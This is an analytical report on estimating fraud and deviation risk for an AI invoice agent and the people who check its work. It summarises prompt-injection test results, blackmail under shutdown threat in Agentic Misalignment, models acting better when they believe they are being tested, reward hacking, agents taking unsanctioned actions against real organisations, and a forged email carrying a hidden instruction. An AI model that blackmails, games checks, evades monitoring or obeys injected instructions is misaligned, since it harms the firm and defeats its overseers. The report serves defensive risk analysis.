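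Different tests can rank models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attacks using hidden instructions had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna was the more vulnerable of the two, with an attack success rate of 43.9% after 15 attempts. Baek and colleagues found that the results of agent security studies are hard to compare because the studies use such varied measures and seldom test defences against adaptive attackers.

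How often attacks succeed still depends heavily on the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the company says it funds itself. Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Models that anyone can download and run were generally easier to manipulate than those available only through their developers.

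### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the invoice agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent runs. If its true deviation rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The clean test is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%, or ten deviations in a month of 1,000 invoices. When a test finds no deviations, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To support a claim of fewer than 1 deviation in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 runs without a deviation.

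These runs must be independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running the agent 300 times on the same invoice shows how reliably it handles that invoice, but gives little evidence about others. In the browser test, Anthropic protected Opus 5 with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.2% on the attack success rate. If attempts within a scenario nearly always have the same result, only the 129 scenarios count as independent, and the limit is about 2.3%.

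Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the testers did not include. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time. The two results are compatible because they measure the success of different attackers. Rehberger's sample was small, and Heaton is a technology consultant writing a commentary, but even a rough figure of that size is far above any limit calculated from the first test.

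A zero may also mean that a test has become too easy. Anthropic stopped reporting one benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic's automated attacker for coding had practised on earlier models, and the company had not yet started the public competition in which people attack Opus 5 directly. Opus 5's low rates for coding may therefore rise when attackers adapt to it.

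### When an agent pursues another outcome

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models could read and send email. In one scenario, the agent discovered that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the agent's assigned goal and the company's plans, the models behaved safely. Instructions against the harmful behaviour made it rarer but did not end it.

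With 100 runs per model, the 95% interval around 96% is about 90 to 98%. The larger uncertainty is whether the scenario resembles real work. The researchers deliberately closed off milder options and placed the incriminating facts close together, which may have made blackmail look like the obvious next step. They also knew of no such case in actual use. The study is good evidence that these models could act this way under pressure, but very weak evidence about how often an agent in an accounts department would do so.

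Reward hacking is more relevant to the invoice agent's job. It means exploiting a loophole to score well without completing the task, as when the agent skips a check to clear the queue and reports the check as complete. On Gray Swan's tracker, the reward hacking rate across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* points out that a model's results can differ significantly between reward hacking and prompt injection, so one score cannot be used to estimate the other.

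In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security exercise. That is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 14.4%. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the figure does not describe the products the public can buy.

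The 8% also pools seven models, and the results by model are far apart:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 14% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 7% |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They assume independent runs, but one agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent.

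It is also not entirely clear what the role specification was. The agents had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people or limit their internet use. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also acted this way when they had everything they needed. For the invoice agent, the comparable risk is an impossible target, such as a queue it cannot clear by Friday without skipping checks.

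Other denominators give much smaller rates. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cyber security test runs found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about 1 in 47,000 runs. However, these cases occurred in misconfigured tests that let the models reach the internet, and most of the other runs presumably offered no such opportunity. Anthropic also monitored its own use of Opus 5 and detected attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single piece of model output, and one task may need many. If the invoice agent used 20 completions per invoice, a rate of 0.01% would mean two attempts a month. The monitoring can miss attempts, so the true rate may be higher.

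### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

The firm might have one or two more AI agents review the first one's work. Suppose two reviewers each miss 2% of false requests. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of false requests. But if both use the same model, wording that misleads one will often mislead the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

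A simple way to calculate it is to split each reviewer's misses into a shared part and a separate part. If *β* is the shared fraction and *p* is the miss rate, then

chance that both miss = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If half of the misses are shared, this gives 0.01 + 0.01² = 0.0101, or about 1%. The second reviewer halves the miss rate instead of cutting it fifty-fold. The result is close to the 1.02% that the THERP formula for high dependence gives for two people. A third reviewer built on the same model would leave the rate at about 1%, because the shared misses remain.

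The firm can measure *β* by giving both reviewers the same 1,000 false requests. Each should miss about 20. If their misses are independent, they will probably have none or one in common. Ten in common would mean that half of each reviewer's misses are shared. The result holds only for the kinds of request in the test. An attacker who searches for wording that deceives this model may push the shared fraction close to 1.

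Two different models can fail together as well if, like the clerk and the manager, both rely on the first agent's summary.

Anthropic argues that the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. Using different information makes shared failures less likely, but an attack that looks harmless throughout could still pass both. To support the claim, Anthropic would need to show how often each layer misses an attack and how often both miss the same one. Its published browser results give only the combined effect. Rehberger's success against Claude Code is a reason for doubt, though it does not show how much the layers' failures overlap.

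### Whether human reliability analysis carries over

Kürtz's mapping from employees to AI agents also pairs a person's guesses with an AI model's invented facts. He argues that in both cases the wish to be helpful outweighs accuracy when knowledge is lacking. He hopes the comparison will help people predict where agents will take the easiest option.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) matches each of twelve well-known causes of human error with a counterpart in AI agents. The table shows six of these pairs and adds examples from the invoice firm.

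| Cause of human error | Proposed counterpart in an agent | Example in the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The task needs more context than the agent can process | A long email thread crowds out the firm's instructions |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than the model can respond | A supplier sends corrections while the agent is drafting the payment |
| Complacency | The agent relies on its training over new information | It assumes an invoice has the usual layout |
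| Distraction | Other text draws its attention away from a policy | It overlooks the rule on new accounts while answering a complaint |
| Pressure | It puts speed ahead of accuracy | It skips the supplier record to finish the queue |
| Norms | Habits learned in training conflict with the firm's policy | It corrects an apparent typing error in an account number |

Bellay and colleagues mainly argue that safety practice for people has long assumed that mistakes are unavoidable but manageable. Engineers change the surrounding system so that a mistake is less likely or does less harm, instead of concentrating on the individual's faults. Bellay and colleagues want developers of AI agents to do the same, in addition to improving the model. Their argument applies even if agents don't closely resemble people, as long as agents sometimes fail and nobody can train every failure away. The paper is a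 short proposal without measurements.

The list of causes is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. For example, the clerk tires during an afternoon and recovers overnight, whereas the agent's equivalent of fatigue depends on how much text it has to handle and may disappear when it starts a new task, so there is no reason to expect the same multiplier to fit both. SPAR-H's factor of 10 for a poor display is equally doubtful for the agent, which may have no trouble comparing two account numbers that are pages apart.

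Bellay and colleagues also think agents are often less stable than people. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, which makes any fixed multiplier unreliable. They add that an agent may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it to itself and eventually accept it. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of accepting the action in each of 50 rounds, its chance of accepting it at least once during the task would be 4.9%. An analyst who tested only the first round would miss nearly all of that risk.

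The firm can rerun an agent under controlled conditions, which it cannot do with a person. To learn whether a cluttered invoice causes mistakes, it can run the agent on 300 cluttered invoices and then on clean versions of the same ones. If the agent makes 18 mistakes on the first set and 6 on the second, clutter multiplies the error rate by an estimated factor of 3. The same test would not work on the clerk, because she would remember the invoices. For agents, these measurements can replace HRA's default probabilities and multipliers, but HRA's careful definitions of failure and opportunity remain useful.

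A drawback of copying an agent is that all the copies may make the same mistake on a confusing invoice. Ten clerks differ in experience and temperament, so the same invoice may deceive two of them and alert the others.

Estimates for agents also go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, prompt injection succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of those against its successor, Opus 5. The older Sonnet 5 did better than both, at 0.93%, so a newer model is not always safer. The firm should keep its test cases and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model or the administrator changes the agent's prompt or tools.

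Finally, an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, it may deviate more often in use than in testing. Tests can also overstate the rate, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may see no harm in breaking the rules.

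One way to investigate this is to change the evidence. After one of the cyber security incidents, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, then ran the model again. It still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is a single incident, and the results of AISI's analysis of what its own agents believed have so far been mixed.

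An agent's written output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than other recent Claude models did, but Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity found cases in which it appeared to consider how a grader would judge it without mentioning this. The invoice firm can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by hiding altered copies of real invoices in the ordinary queue, as it does when testing the clerk.

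## Calculating the risk when an attacker picks the target

Tests of the clerk and the agent measure how often each fails on a particular mix of cases, but a fraudster chooses his own cases. He can limit himself to the kind of invoice that confuses people and send it on the day that suits him best. Multiplying average failure rates can therefore misstate the risk of fraud, even if every rate is correct for accidents.

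### Fault trees and attack trees

Suppose a false account number can enter the supplier record in three ways, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 (illustrative figures, far too high for a real firm). If these are independent accidents, a fault tree gives the chance of at least one as 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. If they are instead the chances of success for three attacks, and the fraudster can try only one, he chooses the best and succeeds with probability 0.3. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows the same contrast with a small tree whose top value is 0.455 for accidents and 0.35 for attacks.

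The attacker's chance of success is lower only because he gets one try. If he can try all three routes, it rises to 0.50. The two calculations also support different repairs. Closing the 0.1 route reduces the chance of an accident from 0.50 to 0.44, but makes no difference to a fraudster who would use the 0.3 route.

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath. To open a safe, for example, a thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Where the branches are alternatives, the attacker takes the cheapest. Where he must complete several steps, their costs add up. Here is a small attack tree for the invoice firm's original design, with invented costs:

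| Way to get a false account number into the record | What the fraudster needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive the agent, and the clerk through its summary | A genuine invoice to copy ($200) and a convincing email ($800) | $1,000 |
| Replace the supplier's telephone number first | The same, plus another forged email and someone to answer the clerk's call ($1,500) | $2,500 |
| Bribe the clerk | Money | $15,000 |

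The attack costs $1,000. The telephone check alone raises the cost only to $2,500, because the fraudster replaces the recorded telephone number. Protecting the recorded numbers as well raises it to $15,000. Until the firm has done both, paying the clerk more to deter bribery would not raise the cost. In Schneier's own example, better pay raises the price of bribing the person who knows the combination from $20,000 to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief hires thugs to threaten that person instead.

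The cheapest route also depends on the attacker. Schneier notes that organised criminals may risk prison, but bored graduate students testing a system will rarely use bribery or blackmail.

A threat model needs to cover both accidents and attacks. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) does this by giving each accidental failure a probability and each attack step a cost, and keeping the two measures separate. It then lists the attacker's best options, where any option with a higher chance of success also costs more. The method also covers attackers who watch for an accidental failure before acting, such as a fraudster who acts after learning that a clerk is ill.

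Measures against accidents can conflict with measures against attacks. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses as many of 14 methods as possible to model a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. It concludes that such interactions are still poorly understood. The firm's week-long hold on every new account number creates a similar conflict, because it hinders fraud but delays payments to honest suppliers.

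### An attacker who waits

The clerk's estimated miss rate is 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.67 at month end, when a tenth of invoices arrive. The average across all invoices is 0.16, but a fraudster can wait until month end, when the clerk is more likely to miss the fraud.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who acts only when his chance of success reaches some level *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* high and waits longer. The "probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs" therefore depends on his patience, which the defender usually doesn't know. For example, a fraudster who wants at least an even chance of success will wait until month end to send a fake invoice, while one who accepts a 5% chance will send it today.

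Averages can also hide the difference between two improvements:

| Improvement | Clerk's average miss rate | Miss rate for a fraudster who waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| A better screen halves her misses on ordinary days | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| A temporary assistant cuts her month-end misses to 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

Both improvements prevent about the same number of accidental losses, but only the assistant makes fraud harder.

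### When the clerk relies on the agent

Suppose the agent misses 5% of forged changes to bank details, and the clerk would miss 10% if she judged them independently. Together they would let through 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of forgeries. If she sees only the agent's summary, she is more likely to miss the forgeries that deceived the agent. Under high dependence, her miss rate for those forgeries rises to 55%, and together they let through 0.05 × 0.55 = 2.75%.

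| How the clerk's check depends on the agent | Clerk misses, after the agent | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| High dependence | 55% | 2.75% | 43% |
| Complete dependence | 100% | 5% | 64% |

The 55% comes from a formula for dependence between human tasks in nuclear plants. Applying the formula to a person who checks an AI agent is an assumption, and the figure may be too generous. If the clerk has only the summary, and it lists the supplier as the source of the change request, she will approve every forgery that the agent accepts, which is complete dependence.

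The last column also assumes that the result of each attempt is independent of the others, which is not true of real attempts. If the fraudster sends the same email 20 times and always gets the same result, his chance of success under high dependence stays at 2.75%. If he learns from each failure, it could exceed 43%. He may also get fewer than 20 attempts, because one forgery that the clerk recognises can alert the whole firm.

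### How far people defer to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed the ratings suggested to them came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

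The last column of the table, calculated for this report, estimates the share of cases in which a wrong suggestion leads automatically to a wrong rating. For comparison, the formula for high dependence sets this share at 50%.

| Radiologists | Errors when the suggestion was right | Errors when it was wrong | Estimated automatic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 69% |
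| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 45% |

Only the most experienced group did slightly better than high dependence predicts. The shares are probably somewhat too high, because the calculation uses errors made with correct suggestions in place of errors made with no suggestion. Radiologists might also defer less to a real product that had given them many bad suggestions. But they could see the mammogram, whereas the clerk may see only the summary.

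*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. In a simulated diagnosis study it describes, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than at baseline. Giving reasons for a recommendation did not reliably help, and sometimes increased trust in wrong ones. The firm should therefore not expect the clerk to catch more forgeries just because the agent explains its summary.

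Confidence is a poor guide to whether a check worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its tests, and sometimes code with silent faults, which passed the tests. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling very sure of their work. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others misread evidence of it. A forged change of bank details is also a silent fault, because every later payment goes through normally until the real supplier complains.

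None of these experiments involved an agent under an attacker's control. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with 303 participants in nine everyday and professional scenarios, and only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. In some scenarios, experts in the subject were more susceptible than others. Noticing deception is not quite the same as refusing a harmful request, so the 91.4% who noticed nothing can't be used as the clerk's miss rate, but the result does make 55% look less pessimistic.

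Some users don't check at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effects. Attackers may also exploit the approver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

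There is also evidence that expert oversight can work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists who worked with the language model AMIE made fewer errors overall and usually identified its invented statements. They reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of its responses, not counting any they missed. One cardiologist noticed that AMIE had described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. The clerk can make such a comparison only if she has a source other than the agent.

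### Persuasive agents

An agent might not only give the clerk a wrong summary but also argue with her when she hesitates, either because a fraudster has taken control of it or because it is pursuing an aim of its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

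In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

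In a further experiment, people received a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points. The AI increased it by 21.3 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so false claims may have helped too.

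Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems could influence the people who audit them, but they tested political opinions and small donations, and nobody in their experiments had a duty to check anything. A clerk comparing account numbers may be harder to persuade. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not protect the firm, because an approval takes effect long before the clerk changes her mind. Based on the experiment with limited replies, a simpler precaution would be to have the agent fill in a short form with fixed fields and give it no way to chat with the clerk.

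### The insider who weighs gain and loss

A dishonest clerk needs no persuading. If she weighs what she could gain against what she could lose, the firm can estimate how often it must inspect her work. Suppose an undetected fraud gains her *G*, and an inspection always detects the fraud, takes the money back and costs her a penalty *P*, such as lost wages. If the firm inspects a share *q* of her approvals at random, a fraud brings her on average

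(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *P*

This falls to zero when

*q* = *G* / (*G* + *P*)

With a gain of $20,000 and a penalty of $80,000, fraud stops being profitable on average when the firm inspects 20,000 / (20,000 + 80,000) = 20% of payments. The firm would have to inspect 200 of its 1,000 monthly payments, which would take about seven hours at two minutes each.

The required inspection rate depends heavily on the assumptions. If an inspection detects only half of frauds, the rate doubles to 40%. If the gain is $80,000, the rate rises to 50% even with perfect inspections. One false account number can redirect a large supplier's payments for months, so the firm might as well inspect all ten monthly changes of bank details and save random inspection for ordinary payments. The firm can also limit the possible gain. Cutting it to $10,000 lowers the required rate to about 11%.

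The inspections must be unpredictable. If the manager always inspects the first 200 payments of the month, the clerk will wait for the 201st. The clerk must also know that inspections happen and believe that she will be penalised if caught. Even then, someone desperate for money may take a risk with an expected loss, while a cautious person may refuse one with an expected gain.

### Whether an AI agent can be deterred

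Brown and Cox point out that deterrence is important in security but has no place in risk calculations for safety systems, because an attacker may respond to the threat of punishment and a valve does not. An AI agent does not fit neatly into the same category as either the attacker or the valve.

Stated consequences may affect how an agent behaves. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading language models in 28 professional scenarios, comparing neutral versions with versions that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. Rates of deception varied substantially with the conditions, and a low rate in the neutral version could hide a weakness. If an incentive written into the task can increase deception, a warning about inspections might reduce it.

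The inspection formula needs a penalty, but it is unclear what an AI agent loses when it is caught. It has no wages, and it may not remember a warning from one task to the next unless the firm repeats it in the system prompt. A developer can penalise bad behaviour in training, but that changes the model's tendencies in advance and does not require the agent to weigh the risk of getting caught. A threat could even do harm, since Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggests that warning an agent that the firm will replace it might give it a new motive to misbehave.

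The firm can test whether a warning deters the agent from skipping checks by running the same invoices with and without a notice that the firm inspects 20% of payments. If the agent skips 40 checks in 1,000 without the notice and 10 with it, the notice is worth keeping, even if the firm doesn't know why it works. However, an agent that behaves well only when it expects an inspection may still skip checks where it doesn't expect one. If the firm hasn't run this test, the threat model should count inspections of the agent only as a way to find deviations, not to deter them.

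### Putting probabilities on an opponent

Analysts disagree about how much of this arithmetic belongs in security. Ezell and colleagues, whose work Brown and Cox criticise, regard expected losses as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They see no fundamental difference between probabilities for terrorism and those for natural or engineered systems. A practical argument for this view is that a firm with a fixed budget has to rank its options somehow, and others can at least question estimates that are written down.

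The firm can also rank some safeguards correctly when its estimates are poor. For example, if the clerk gets information that the fraudster did not write, and her miss rate falls from 55% to 10%, the combined risk falls by a factor of 5.5 whether the agent passes 1% of forgeries or 50%.

The objection to calculating risk in this case is that an attacker reacts to the defence and may know more than the defender. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, which he expects the defender to have prepared for, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to succeed. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he learned it.

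Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill 1,000,000 people. The defender can protect one target heavily, reducing the deaths to 100,000, or both lightly, reducing them to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts attack B and protects only that target. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that he learns it would not, and he then switches to A. Protecting B alone saves 540,000 lives on average:

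0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Protecting both saves more:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The original probabilities were correct, but the analysis left out what the attacker could learn. Asking analysts to allow for this in their estimates may not help. In a reply in the same journal, Brown and Cox argue that such estimates can be "worse than useless" if the attacker knows things the analysts do not. They recommend listing the probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad.

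Budde and colleagues also think the probabilities of attack steps are very hard to know, whereas engineers can usefully estimate how long a machine part will last. The 2.75% figure for the invoice firm combines a test of the agent, a formula for human operators and a guess about the fraudster's skill, yet it looks as exact as a measured failure rate.

The firm can keep using probabilities for accidents, where past cases are a reasonable guide, and use ranges for attacks. It might record that a forgery of the kind it has tested succeeds in 0.5% to 5% of attempts, depending on how much the clerk relies on the agent, and that it has no figure for a fraudster who adapts. It is safer to assume that such a fraudster will eventually deceive the agent, and to compare safeguards by how much he could then steal.

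## Limiting what one deceived or disloyal component can do

To turn a threat model into a list of requirements, the analyst takes each person and agent in turn and asks which of the system's guarantees would still hold if that component did the worst its authority permits. The cause matters little, because a clerk who has been bribed, one who has been deceived and one who has stopped reading what they approve can all approve the same false change, and a safeguard that stops the first will usually stop the other two.

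OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) measures the worst case by the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can bring about before an independent decision is required. The measure works equally well for people. The table applies it to the invoice firm as it now operates, with the clerk making the telephone calls.

| Component | Worst it can do alone | Requirement |
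|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Mislead the clerk and the manager about any invoice, and save false notes for later months | Nothing the agent writes can change the supplier record or release a payment by itself |
| Clerk | Redirect a supplier's payments to any account, because she makes the call, enters the number and approves the change | One person cannot both confirm a change and approve it |
| Manager | Order the clerk to skip the calls | The person who makes the calls does not take orders about them from the manager |
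| Administrator | Give the agent a tool that edits the supplier record directly | A second person must approve new tools and wider permissions |

### Dividing authority among people

Most of these requirements are older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the permissions the job needs. A mistake or deception can then do less damage, and an investigator has fewer programs and users to check. The invoice agent, for example, doesn't need permission to delete emails or export the whole supplier record.

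Least privilege cannot remove permissions that the job requires, and the agent must be able to read outsiders' emails and draft payments. For such cases, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege. A lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust will open it.

Clark and Wilson applied this idea to company accounts in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They divide a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who controls all four can pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrive. Under separation of duty, a different person performs each step, so the fraud needs accomplices. Clark and Wilson add that a firm can choose the people for each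 transaction at random, so that a conspirator cannot know whom to recruit. They also bar anyone who certifies a program from running it, which in the invoice firm would stop the administrator from approving payments.

Nuclear security has the strictest version, the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. The invoice firm's manager fails the second condition when he countersigns from the clerk's summary. People who work with nuclear weapons also undergo screening throughout their service, covering matters such as health, finances and reliability.

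Screening staff and requiring two people to act together have both failed. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) warns organisations not to assume that background checks solve the problem, that insiders never conspire or that staff follow security rules. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her together. In 2004, robbers forced two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast to help them steal about £26 million by holding the officials' families hostage. Screening could not have prevented this, because both officials were honest until their families were taken.

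Thefts can also escape detection if each one is small enough. In 1992, an employee at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, in amounts small enough to pass as normal losses. A system that limits the size of each payment therefore also needs a limit on the monthly total.

### Fixed limits outside the model

An agent's instructions cannot serve as a limit, since a deceived agent may ignore them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies to check every tool call with separate software that refuses any call no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder long ago recommended the same principle of basing access on permission instead of exclusion.

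OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The invoice firm would therefore put controls on the payment interface and the supplier record. The interface could refuse any payment that goes to an account missing from the record, exceeds the amount on the purchase order, or takes the supplier over its monthly total.

Limits must specify the kind of action an agent may take, such as "pay an invoice that matches an order", as well as numerical maximums. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount are permissible, but renewing a contract is a legal commitment that nobody asked the agent to make. However, according to Ariel Fogel, a security researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains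 Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), lists of permitted actions made some attacks easier because they already allowed the commands the attacker needed.

### From untrusted source to dangerous action

An analyst can decide where to place limits by tracing how text from outsiders could influence consequential actions. OpenAI uses this approach, called source-sink analysis, for ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The attacker needs both, so the designer can block the path at either end or anywhere between. OpenAI's system tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to an outside address. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks ChatGPT from sending it.

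In the invoice firm, the sources are the shared mailbox, the invoices that purchasing staff forward and the agent's saved notes. The obvious sinks are payments and changes to bank details. Tracing the paths adds two more: changes to suppliers' telephone numbers, which the firm uses to confirm bank details, and additions to the agent's notes, which it relies on in later months.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reduces this analysis to a quick test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

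- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision, which usually means a person's approval. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to forward the user's private correspondence to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to private mail, or can send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft. An agent may also change which of the three it has partway through a session, for instance by searching the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

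The invoice agent has the first two properties. Whether it has the third depends on how the clerk reviews its drafts. They change nothing until she approves them, but if she relies on the agent's summary, the firm follows the rule formally but loses most of its protection.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that it does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. A user can also defeat the rule by confirming a warning without reading it. Fogel calls the rule a helpful rule of thumb but adds that researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents with only two of the properties.

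### A bank-change request in CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds separation into the agent. It extends an earlier proposal by the software developer Simon Willison, in which one language model plans the work and uses tools but never sees outside text, while a second model reads outside text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains a flaw that DeepMind's researchers found in his proposal. An attacker who cannot add a step to the plan can still corrupt the data that a legitimate step uses, such as the address to which the agent sends a document. CaMeL therefore also labels every value with its origin and who may read it.

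Suppose the clerk types, "Prepare the change of bank details that Harrow Paper asks for in its latest email." The email from Harrow Paper, a supplier made up for this example, is a forgery. It contains the fraudster's account number and a hidden instruction to also replace the supplier's telephone number.

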